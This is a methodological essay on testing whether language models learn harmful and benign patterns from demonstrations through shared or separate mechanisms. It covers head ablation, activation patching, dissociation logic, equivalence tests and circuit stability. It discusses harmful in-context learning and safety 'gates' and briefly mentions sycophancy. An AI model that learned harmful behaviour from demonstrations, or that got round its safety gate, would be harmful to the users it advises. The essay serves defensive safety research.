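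Halawi and colleagues took their findings to suggest that models often process benign and harmful behaviour differently. The small loss of accuracy when the demonstrations had correct labels seems to support this, but the model could have given most of the correct answers without any demonstrations.

To see roughly how much this could matter, suppose that the intact GPT-J, which averaged 65.5% with correct demonstrations, would have scored 62% with none (an invented figure), and that the ablation left this baseline unchanged. The correct demonstrations would then have added 3.5 points, and losing 1.3 of them would remove more than a third of the benefit. That is proportionally about as large as the ablation's effect on the gap between correct and false demonstrations.

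The selection score is another reason for doubt, because it doesn't depend on whether a label is true. A head that finds earlier items of the same class and copies their label will copy false labels when the prompt contains them and, presumably, true labels when it contains those instead. Removing the head lowers accuracy only slightly in a prompt with true labels if the model can produce those labels in another way.

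Halawi and colleagues came close to a fairer test. In one variant of the film-review task, they replaced "positive" and "negative" with the letters A and B, so the model could learn what each letter meant only from the demonstrations. They examined the model's provisional answers at each layer on this variant, but ran the ablation on the 14 ordinary datasets. Removing the five heads while the model learned these arbitrary but harmless labels would have shown whether the heads also support benign learning.

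### Six heads and a harmless falsehood

Ye and colleagues ran an ablation on off-by-one addition, a task that a model can't do without demonstrations. After 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, the expected answer to 3+3 is 7. Learning this pattern is benign even though the sums are false.

They traced the behaviour in Gemma 2 9B to three groups of heads. At each demonstrated answer, the first group attends to the equals sign just before it and seems to detect that the answer is not the expected one. The second group, six heads in later layers, carries the resulting "add one" function to the new sum. The third group, in the last two layers, helps produce the final answer. The six heads in the second group have different effects. For instance, one raises the probability of the next number up, while another favours all digits larger than the ordinary answer.

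With sixteen demonstrations, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. After counterfactual ablation of the six heads, it gave the ordinary sum every time, which shows that the ablation had not simply broken the model's arithmetic. Ablating six random heads made almost no difference.

Ye and colleagues then removed the same six heads while the model performed other tasks with a similar twist, including giving sums that are two too high, choosing the letter after the right one in multiple-choice questions, shifting letters of the alphabet as in a Caesar cipher, and adding in base 8. Accuracy on the twisted version fell substantially in every case, but not to zero for the multiple-choice questions or the cipher, so other components must contribute to those two tasks.

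Ciphers and base-8 arithmetic are legitimate tasks, so removing the six heads to stop the model learning false sums would also damage useful abilities. The base-8 result is weaker than it sounds, because the model was already poor at the task. When the base-10 answer needed both digits changed, the intact model changed both in only 16 of 100 cases, and after the ablation it never changed a digit.

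These heads may not be Gemma's counterparts to the five in GPT-J. The GPT-J heads copy, but Ye and colleagues chose sums whose answers did not appear earlier in the prompt, so copying could not produce the right response. A researcher who tested only false sums might have called the six heads falsehood heads and missed that they also help with a cipher. Ye and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's mistaken views, may involve a similar mechanism, but they did not test this.

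### What a fair benign task requires

A benign task can show that an ablation spares in-context learning only if the model needs the demonstrations to succeed. The model should score near the floor without them, and with them it should score about as high as it does on the harmful pattern. Many of the scores that researchers report as evidence of preserved ability come from tasks that don't meet these conditions.

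| Benign test | What the model must learn from the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Film reviews with true labels | Little beyond the format |
| General-knowledge questions after five examples | Little beyond the format |
| Following a written instruction | Nothing |
| Film reviews labelled A or B | Which letter means "positive" |
| Off-by-one addition | The extra step |
| Advice that opens with a colour | The rule |

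The benign task should also require the same kind of operation as the harmful one. Arbitrary letters are a good match for false labels because both can be copied from earlier demonstrations, whereas off-by-one addition requires a calculation. The colour rule is a reasonable choice for reckless advice. For jailbreaking, the model could learn to answer harmless requests that it normally refuses by mistake.

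A test of instruction following is an unreliable substitute for a test of learning from examples, even though it is easy to run and users care about the ability. Davidson and colleagues found that the most important heads for instructions and for demonstrations overlapped only partly. An ablation could therefore leave a model able to obey "open every answer with a colour" but unable to learn the same rule from examples.

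General benchmarks can also miss damage close to the behaviour that a defence targets. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of steering a model's activations to stop it answering particular harmful requests. For each request, they wrote ten similar but harmless prompts. Five kept the request's structure but changed the subject, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question. They measured the share of these prompts that the model still answered and compared it with the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

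With one method, MMLU accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. The same method lowered Gemma 3 4B's MMLU accuracy by 0.52 points and the share of neighbours it answered by 22 points. Another method lowered Mistral 7B's MMLU accuracy by more than 10 points but the share of neighbours it answered by only 3.4 points, so neither measure can replace the other.

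*PatchBench* covers steering and refusals, not the removal of heads, and its neighbours don't test learning from demonstrations, but its method can also be used here. For reckless financial advice, the neighbours could be other rules taught with the same financial questions, and the gamble rule taught with pretend money. The MMLU prompts each contained five worked examples, but a benchmark can include demonstrations and still measure very little about in-context learning.

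In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) give an example that does involve learning from a prompt. A model that reads enough biographical facts about someone may begin to answer as that person. To prevent this, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 200 ordinary instructions and 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, teaching it to respond to the Hitler prompts as though the facts were absent.

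Two of the four training methods eliminated persona adoption across a test set of 44 figures, which included harmless cultural icons as well as villains. These defences therefore seem to have removed a benign form of in-context learning along with the harmful one. Yet scores on samples of MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, stayed within 0.02% of the original model's. Some developers might welcome a model that adopts no personas, but they could not have detected this change from those benchmark scores.

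### Random heads and heads with two roles

Removing any attention heads can change a model's scores, and sometimes improves them. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) removed the 2% of heads in each layer that scored highest as induction heads, and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads. In their smallest model, trained only on ordinary text, the score on simple in-context tasks fell by 22.6% without the induction heads and rose by 17.0% without the random ones. In the largest, which has a billion parameters, the score fell by 19.5% without the induction heads and by 4.0% without the random ones.

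One random set of heads is therefore a poor control. A researcher could draw 100 random sets, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set, and see where the selected set's effect falls among theirs. If no random set has as large an effect, the p-value is about 0.01. To test whether certain heads matter more for harmful learning than for benign learning, the effect to compare is the drop in harmful learning minus the drop in benign learning. Random ablation might also impair reckless advice more than the colour rule, simply because longer or subtler patterns are easier to disrupt.

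Removing random heads as a control can't detect heads that have two functions. Yin and Steinhardt had this problem when they compared induction heads with function-vector heads (those with the largest causal effect on the demonstrated task) in twelve models. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy after ten demonstrations more than removing random heads did, which seemed to confirm that induction heads drive in-context learning.

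Induction heads and function-vector heads were related. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both types, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the leading heads of each type typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. As Yin and Steinhardt removed more induction heads, up to 20% of the total, they also removed more function-vector heads.

They therefore repeated the ablation, but when they removed induction heads, they spared any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

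A study of harm can use the same method by removing the heads that rank highest for reckless advice, except any in the top 2% for the colour rule, and then doing the reverse. If the model still learns reckless advice after the first ablation, the apparent dependence of that learning on special heads came from heads that serve both patterns. If reckless learning falls sharply and colour learning doesn't, the case for special heads is stronger, provided that the same test doesn't also separate the colour rule from the pot rule.

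The exclusion rule spares some top-ranked heads and removes weaker ones in their place, so some of the damage would disappear even if the spared heads had nothing to do with the other task. To estimate this effect, the researcher can instead spare the same number of equally high-ranked heads that are unimportant for the other task. The cut-off is also arbitrary, and heads just below it may still serve both patterns, so it helps to try several cut-offs.

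Yin and Steinhardt's results also depended on what they measured. Besides accuracy, they recorded how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the result for accuracy. A study that scored reckless advice by one measure and the colour rule by another could find such a difference even if the models learned both by the same mechanism.

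### Heads that work against each other

Removing attention heads that support the right answer together with heads that oppose it can hide the effect of each group. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* calls the supporting heads writers and the opposing heads cancellers. It identified both groups in three Pythia models on two families of number rules, then removed them on 500 new prompts for each combination of model and rule family.

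Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the log-probability margin in favour of the right answer by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left the margin almost unchanged, so a researcher who had only ablated all these heads at once would have concluded that none of them mattered.

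The intact models were right only 55% to 61% of the time on questions with two possible answers. They had barely learned the rules, so it is unclear how large the opposing group would be in a model that had learned them well. Accuracy and margin also sometimes moved in opposite directions. In one combination, removing both groups lowered the average margin by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points, which can happen when a few large losses in margin outweigh many small gains.

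A head's role can also change with the task. One group of heads worked against the correct answer on number rules but supported it when the smallest model had to name antonyms. Removing the group on the antonym task lowered the correct answer's score by 1.56. On capital cities, the group again worked against the correct answer.

In the finance example, a group of heads might therefore support the colour rule and oppose reckless advice. Removing these heads would make the model worse at the harmless pattern and better at the harmful one. The researcher should determine each head's role separately for each pattern, remove supporters and opponents separately, and report the sign of every effect. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect mixes the two groups in unpredictable proportions. In the Pythia study, such a ranking selected mostly cancellers for one family of rules and mostly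 writers for the other.

### Compensation by other heads

Removing a head changes the inputs to later components, which may then make up for part of the loss. Suppose that one head adds 2 to the log-odds of opening with a colour, and a later head subtracts 1 because it dampens any answer that earlier heads promote strongly. Together they add 1. If a researcher removes the first head, the later one has nothing to dampen, so the log-odds fall by only 1 and the ablation understates the first head's contribution by half.

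To measure this compensation, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding later heads at their outputs from the intact run. In the example, the log-odds would then fall by the full 2, and the compensation is the difference between this drop and the drop in the ordinary ablation. Like patching, holding part of the model fixed creates an unnatural mixture of activations, so this method is better as a supplement to the ordinary ablation than as a replacement. A defender still needs the ordinary result to know how the altered model will behave.

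Other heads may also be able to do the same job as the ones removed. Sabry and Belz found signs of this when they trained some models on text with short copying exercises mixed in. The exercises often produced stronger induction heads, but the models depended less on those heads. Among the models with a billion parameters, removing the top induction heads lowered the score by 8.7% to 14.5% after training with exercises, compared with 19.5% after training on ordinary text alone. They suggest that the early practice produced several heads that could substitute for one another, but they did not track the heads during training to confirm this.

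Redundancy can make a shared mechanism look like two separate ones. For example, the same 20 heads might normally handle both reckless advice and the colour rule, but the model might have spare heads that can take over only the colour rule. Removing the 20 would then impair harmful learning and leave benign learning nearly intact. This result would be useful to a defender, but it would not show that the two kinds of learning normally use different heads.

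Removing progressively more heads helps distinguish these cases. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads and plotted accuracy at every step. If colour learning holds up at first but collapses when the researcher removes the next heads in the colour-learning ranking, spare heads were probably sustaining it. The researcher can also rank the heads again after the first ablation, since heads that had little effect in the intact model may have become important. Patching the 20 heads' outputs from the intact model into other prompts tests whether they carry information about the colour rule. If they do, that is separate evidence that the model normally uses them.

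A head whose removal abolishes learning may only pass on what earlier components computed. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about instruction-following. They copied the weights of individual components from a fine-tuned model into its base version to find where training had stored the ability. The components that best restored the model's internal representation of the instruction were in earlier layers than the heads that collected and routed it. If removing the same late heads stops both harmful and benign learning, the two may share only the final steps of the computation.

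## Reaching a verdict from the results

Comparing vectors, patching activations and removing heads can each give a result that fits more than one hypothesis, so a verdict has to rest on all three results together. The table gives each hypothesis's predictions for a model that has learned both patterns equally well. "Normal" means that the harmful and benign tasks differ no more than the two tasks in the benign reference pair do.

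| Test | One mechanism | Shared learner with a gate | Separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of task vectors | Normal | Normal before the gate acts, perhaps low afterwards | Low |
| Harmful donor in a benign prompt | Normal restoration | Normal restoration | Weak restoration |
| Benign donor in a harmful prompt | Normal restoration | The rule transfers, but the gate may block the behaviour | Weak restoration |
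| Removing heads ranked on benign learning | Both kinds of learning fall | Both fall | Mainly benign learning falls |
| Removing heads ranked on harmful learning | Both fall | Both fall if the heads belong to the learner; only harmful behaviour changes if they belong to the gate | Mainly harmful learning falls |

Low vector similarity can't distinguish a gate from separate learners, because a vector recorded after the gate acts includes the gate's contribution. Patching is more informative. If both kinds of donor work well in prompts of their own kind, and harmful donors also work normally in benign prompts but benign donors fail in harmful ones, a gate is the most likely of the three explanations.

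If removing a set of attention heads reduces both harmful and benign in-context learning, that is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism, since the set may contain heads from two separate mechanisms. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes the same problem in brain injury research, where one injury can damage two unrelated systems because they are next to each other.

### Single and double dissociation

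Neuropsychologists have long used the effects of brain damage to work out which abilities depend on the same system. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. In a double dissociation, damage elsewhere also has the reverse effect. Davies gives the example of two patients, HM and KF. HM had normal short-term memory but could not form new long-term memories, while KF could barely repeat two digits but learned new material normally. Together, the two cases counted against the prevailing view that information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term storage.

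One mechanism can easily produce a single dissociation. Suppose one set of heads supplies the evidence for any demonstrated pattern, and removing some of them lowers the log-odds of following either pattern by 2. Suppose also that reckless advice is harder to learn and the colour rule is near its ceiling. Removing those heads could then reduce the rate of reckless advice more than the rate of following the colour rule.

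| Pattern | Intact model | Heads removed | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reckless advice | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Colour rule | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The heads look specialised for harm, although they contribute equally to both patterns. Standard measures can have the same flaw. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a component's specificity as its effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. Here the specificity for reckless advice would be 46/56, or 0.82, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The losses are equal in log-odds only because the example assumes that the mechanism works on that scale, so it is safer to equate the strength of learning beforehand.

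The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called such results resource artefacts, and showed that a loosely defined double dissociation can also be a resource artefact. This could happen, for example, if the colour rule withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while reckless advice declines steadily.

| Share of the mechanism remaining | Colour rule | Reckless advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
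| 70%, after removing set A | 86% | 63% |
| 20%, after removing set B | 5% | 18% |

Removing set A impairs reckless advice more than the colour rule, and removing set B does the opposite. This meets the usual definition of a double dissociation, but set B has done more damage to the same mechanism. To rule out this explanation, the researcher should compare the two ablations on each task. Performance on the colour rule must be better after removing A than after removing B, and the reverse must hold for reckless advice. Here, performance on both tasks is better after removing A.

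A single process can't produce this crossover if more of it never lowers either score. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, a psychology paper, gives a short proof. A higher colour score after removing A than after removing B implies that removing A leaves more of the process, and a higher reckless score after removing B implies the opposite. The proof doesn't apply if some of the removed heads work against the demonstrated answer, which is another reason to test supporting and opposing heads separately.

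The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed looking for a reversed association, in which two scores move together between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, explain that this pattern rules out a single process even if nobody knows whether more of the process raises or lowers each score, as long as the direction never changes. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* points out that when the directions are known, the double dissociation is sufficient by itself. The directions are usually known in an ablation study, so the crossover is enough.

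### What a double dissociation leaves open

Even a clean crossover doesn't show that two tasks have separate systems. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, damaged a simple logic circuit of a kind used in computer memory. Its two tasks were to repeat each incoming letter and to hold on to one letter while ignoring the rest. Five kinds of damage destroyed only the first ability, nine destroyed only the second, and sixteen destroyed both. The circuit has no separate modules for the two tasks, though a researcher might infer them from these results.

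Two tasks may also share nearly all their components, with each task having one small component of its own. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares this to two people, one allergic to prawns and the other to peanuts, even though the same system digests both foods. Different injuries can also impair two tasks that normally use the same parts, if the tasks have different backups. Uninjured people use their legs and right hand for both writing and fruit-picking. An injured right hand prevents writing but not fruit-picking, because the left hand can take over. Injured legs prevent fruit-picking but not writing, because the writer can sit down.

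Researchers can look for backup heads by removing every head in a group except one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) did this in a small model with several heads that could do the same job. Accuracy was about 98% both without the strongest head and with only that head. If the strongest head had only been removed, and never tested by itself, it would have seemed to do nothing.

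Harmless tasks can dissociate from each other too. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that removing heads that copy meanings impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms much more than it impaired word-for-word copying. Removing heads that copy exact tokens made the models fail at copying nonsense but left them able to do the tasks that depended on meaning. So a double dissociation between reckless advice and the colour rule would be unremarkable if the colour rule and the preference for pots also dissociated.

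Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate systems only by inference to the best explanation, so the strength of that support depends on how plausible the alternatives are. In a safety-trained model, a gate is a very plausible alternative.

### How a gate can look like a second learner

Suppose a single learner adds 4.4 to the log-odds of either pattern after sixteen demonstrations, and a gate lowers the log-odds of reckless advice. Removing set A strengthens the gate by 2. Set B contains some of the learner's heads and some of the gate's, so removing it lowers the learner's contribution by 2 and weakens the gate by 2. The table gives the rates with no demonstrations and with sixteen.

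| Model | Reckless advice | Gain in log-odds | Colour rule | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intact | 2% → 60% | 4.4 | 2% → 60% | 4.4 |
| Set A removed | 0.2% → 17% | 4.4 | 2% → 60% | 4.4 |
| Set B removed | 12% → 60% | 2.4 | 2% → 17% | 2.4 |

After sixteen demonstrations, removing A cuts the rate of reckless advice from 60% to 17% but does not affect the colour rule, while removing B does the reverse. Subtracting the baselines in percentage points barely changes this pattern, because the reckless gain after removing B is 48 points, compared with 15 for the colour rule. In log-odds, however, the two gains are identical. On that scale, removing A leaves learning unchanged, and removing B impairs both kinds equally.

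There is more than one process, as the crossover indicates, but the other process is a gate rather than a second learner. Researchers could not tell a gate from a second learner without measurements from prompts that contain no demonstrations.

This calculation works because the gate has the same effect with and without demonstrations. If demonstrations of reckless advice also loosen the gate, the gain in log-odds includes both the learning and the effect of the looser gate. A gate could even tighten as the learner learns more of a harmful rule. Kadlec and van Rooij give an example that fits this case, in which a score is the sum of one process, *p*, and another equal to −*p*². The score rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. Two processes can therefore produce a reversed association even if one depends entirely on the other.

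Researchers then need a measure of learning that the gate doesn't control. They can teach a harmless marker in the same demonstrations and check whether it still appears when the model declines to give reckless advice. In Dai and Patel's experiment, the neutral phrase appeared in many of Llama's refusals. However, the marker shows only that the model learned something from the demonstrations. Patching can test whether it learned the harmful rule. If activations from a prompt where the model gave cautious advice can transfer the gamble rule to a cooking prompt, the model had learned the rule and something later blocked it.

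Comparing training stages can provide further evidence. A gate created by safety training should be absent or weaker in the base model and appear or strengthen during post-training, while the learner stays much the same. Separate learners become more likely if harmful and benign learning already depend on different heads in the base model, and those heads differ more than the heads for two benign tasks do.

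### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "shared"

A non-significant difference does not establish that harmful and benign in-context learning share a mechanism, just as it does not establish that two sets of demonstrations match. To support a claim of sharing, researchers need to show that any difference is too small to matter, which they can do with an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they must choose the largest difference they would still count as sharing.

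Let Δ be the harm contrast in a patching study, meaning the restoration score with benign donors minus the score with harmful donors, and let δ be the margin. The test has to reject both of these possibilities:

$$\Delta \le -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta \ge \delta$$

Rejecting both null hypotheses, Δ ≤ −δ and Δ ≥ δ, each at the 5% level, is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −δ and δ. Suppose the margin δ is 0.10, the observed contrast is 0.04, and the contrast's standard deviation across independent sets of demonstrations is 0.12.

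| Sets of demonstrations | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.06 to 0.14 | No | Not shown |
| 16 | −0.01 to 0.09 | No | Yes |
| 64 | 0.01 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

With six sets, the result is inconclusive, although it could be mistaken for evidence of a shared mechanism. With 64 sets, the study detects a real difference that is smaller than the margin.

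The margin δ should come from the benign reference pairs or from a practical requirement. If contrasts between harmless topics are usually within 0.10, a harm contrast of that size is unremarkable. A defender might set the margin by how much benign learning they are willing to lose. The researchers should estimate the variation between harmless topics in a pilot, since choosing δ after seeing the main result would invalidate the test. They also need a separate margin for each measure, because equivalence in restoration scores doesn't imply equivalence after ablation.

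*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes close to this approach. It tested whether five Pythia models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Connections found with only one frequency band raised accuracy on that band by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, but the boost on other bands was only 1.6 to 2.9 points smaller. The gap was statistically significant but small compared with the boost. The researchers calculated that their test had an 80% chance of detecting gaps of 1.3 to 2.6 points. They also ran the procedure on small transformers they had trained to use different components for two rules, and it detected the difference. A study that finds no difference between harmful and benign learning needs a similar positive control.

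### What to count and what to resample

A thousand replies are not a thousand independent observations if they share a few sets of demonstrations. An unusually persuasive set will raise the recklessness of every reply that follows it. If each of several sets produces *m* replies, and ρ is the correlation between replies from the same set, *n* replies are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

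independent ones. With ten sets, 100 replies from each and a correlation of 0.1, the thousand replies are worth only about 92. Test questions cluster as well, because ten questions about credit cards are variations on one theme.

The units of analysis should therefore be independent draws of demonstrations and families of related questions. To compute a confidence interval, the researcher can sample the draws and the question families separately with replacement, keep all the replies in the selected combinations, and recalculate the entire contrast. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the contrast varies. The intact and ablated results for each combination should stay together, and so should the harmful and benign results if they come from matched pairs. With only a handful of draws or families, the interval will usually be too narrow, however many times the researcher resamples.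 A claim about harm in general also requires testing several harmful rules.

Resampling also needs care when pairs overlap. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) compared 7,561 analyses of one task, which form more than 28 million pairs. Because these pairs overlap, Mahale resampled the analyses rather than the pairs.

Choosing heads and testing them on the same data exaggerates their importance. If a model has 1,024 heads with no effect, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best-looking head will appear to have an effect of more than 3 points. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses 256 examples to find a circuit and 256 to evaluate it, and repeats the search on three resampled datasets. In a study of harm, all questions from the same family should be used either to choose heads or to test them, not both.

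Testing every head separately also produces false positives. At the 5% level, about 51 of 1,024 useless heads would pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 0.05*k*/1,024, and passes every head up to that rank. With ten draws, a sign-flip test can't give a p-value below about 0.002, so no head can pass unless at least 40 do. A single test of the whole selected set is usually better.

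The test should compare the effects on harmful and benign learning directly. A head may have a significant effect on reckless advice (p = 0.04) and a non-significant one on the colour rule (p = 0.06), but those results are almost the same and don't show that the head is specific to harm.

Researchers should analyse each model separately before combining the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the correlation between a circuit's size and the share of its connections common to all frequency bands was 0.96 when the five models were pooled, but averaged 0.01 within individual models. The pooled figure reflected differences between models. The stages of one model's training aren't independent replications, because each starts from the previous stage's weights. Comparing them can show when a pattern arises, but researchers need other model families to test whether it is general.

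### How stable circuit findings are

Even with good statistics, the result can depend on how researchers search for the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated a common search method on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average intersection over union of only 0.56. In one Llama model, changing how the method averaged its scores and what it patched in reduced the overlap with a typical circuit for the same task to 0.086. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

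The wording of prompts also affects which circuit is found, though estimates of how much differ. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead found the circuit for each prompt separately. In GPT-2 small, prompts testing subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to their template, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Averaging over a dataset may hide such groups. This is a further reason to use the same templates for harmful and benign demonstrations.

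Mahale's study is the broadest test of analytic choices. It varied seven of them, including the search method, the type of ablation and the metric, and took every option from a published implementation. All the analyses examined one task in GPT-2 small. In 73% of pairs, the two analyses gave different short descriptions of the circuit. The most common description located the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59%.

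Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, the analyses disagreed about the main layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The analyses therefore provide some information about where a behaviour is located, but a single analysis is a poor guide.

Different circuits can do the same job. In the largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found with different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, almost as high as the 0.39 for repeated searches within one band. Copying activations between bands worked at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. Mahale reached a less reassuring conclusion, because the circuits in that study agreed about which examples they got right barely more often than chance would predict. However, many of those circuits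 were tiny and performed poorly, and poor approximations can disagree even if the model has only one mechanism. Nearly all the Pythia circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by contrast, recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

Researchers comparing harmful and benign learning should run the whole comparison under several defensible settings, chosen in advance, and report how many of the settings support each verdict. The difference between the harmful and benign circuits may be more stable than either circuit alone, because changing the method affects both, but researchers need to check this.

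### A checklist for published claims

An invented study with common weaknesses concludes that an 8-billion-parameter chat model learns reckless advice through a dedicated set of attention heads. The researchers used one set of sixteen demonstrations for each pattern and 1,000 test questions. The intact model gave reckless advice 60% of the time and followed the colour rule 95% of the time. Removing 20 "reckless heads" lowered reckless advice to 25% and colour-rule following to 90%. Removing 20 "colour heads" lowered them to 52% and 50%.

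| Question | Answer for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Did the model have to learn both patterns, and did it learn them equally well? | It had to learn both, but the colour rule was near its ceiling |
| Do the two ablations cross over on each task? | Yes: 25% against 52% for reckless advice, and 90% against 50% for the colour rule |
| Did the researchers remeasure the rates without demonstrations after each ablation? | No, so a gate could explain the result |
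| Did they test two benign patterns in the same way? | No, so harmless rules might dissociate just as much |
| Did they exchange activations as well as remove heads? | No |
| Did they choose and test the heads on separate data? | No, so the effects are probably exaggerated |
| How many independent sets of demonstrations did they use? | One for each pattern, despite the 1,000 questions |
| If they claim sharing, did they set a margin in advance? | Not applicable, because they claim a difference |
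| Does the result hold with other settings, models and training stages? | They tried one of each |

The crossover suggests that the two sets of heads do different things in these particular prompts, because a ceiling on the colour rule can't explain it. It doesn't show that the model has two learners, since a gate or an ordinary difference between tasks would also explain the crossover. The easiest next step would be to run both ablated models without demonstrations. If the model without the colour heads were reckless by default, a weakened gate would explain at least part of why harmful learning appeared to survive.
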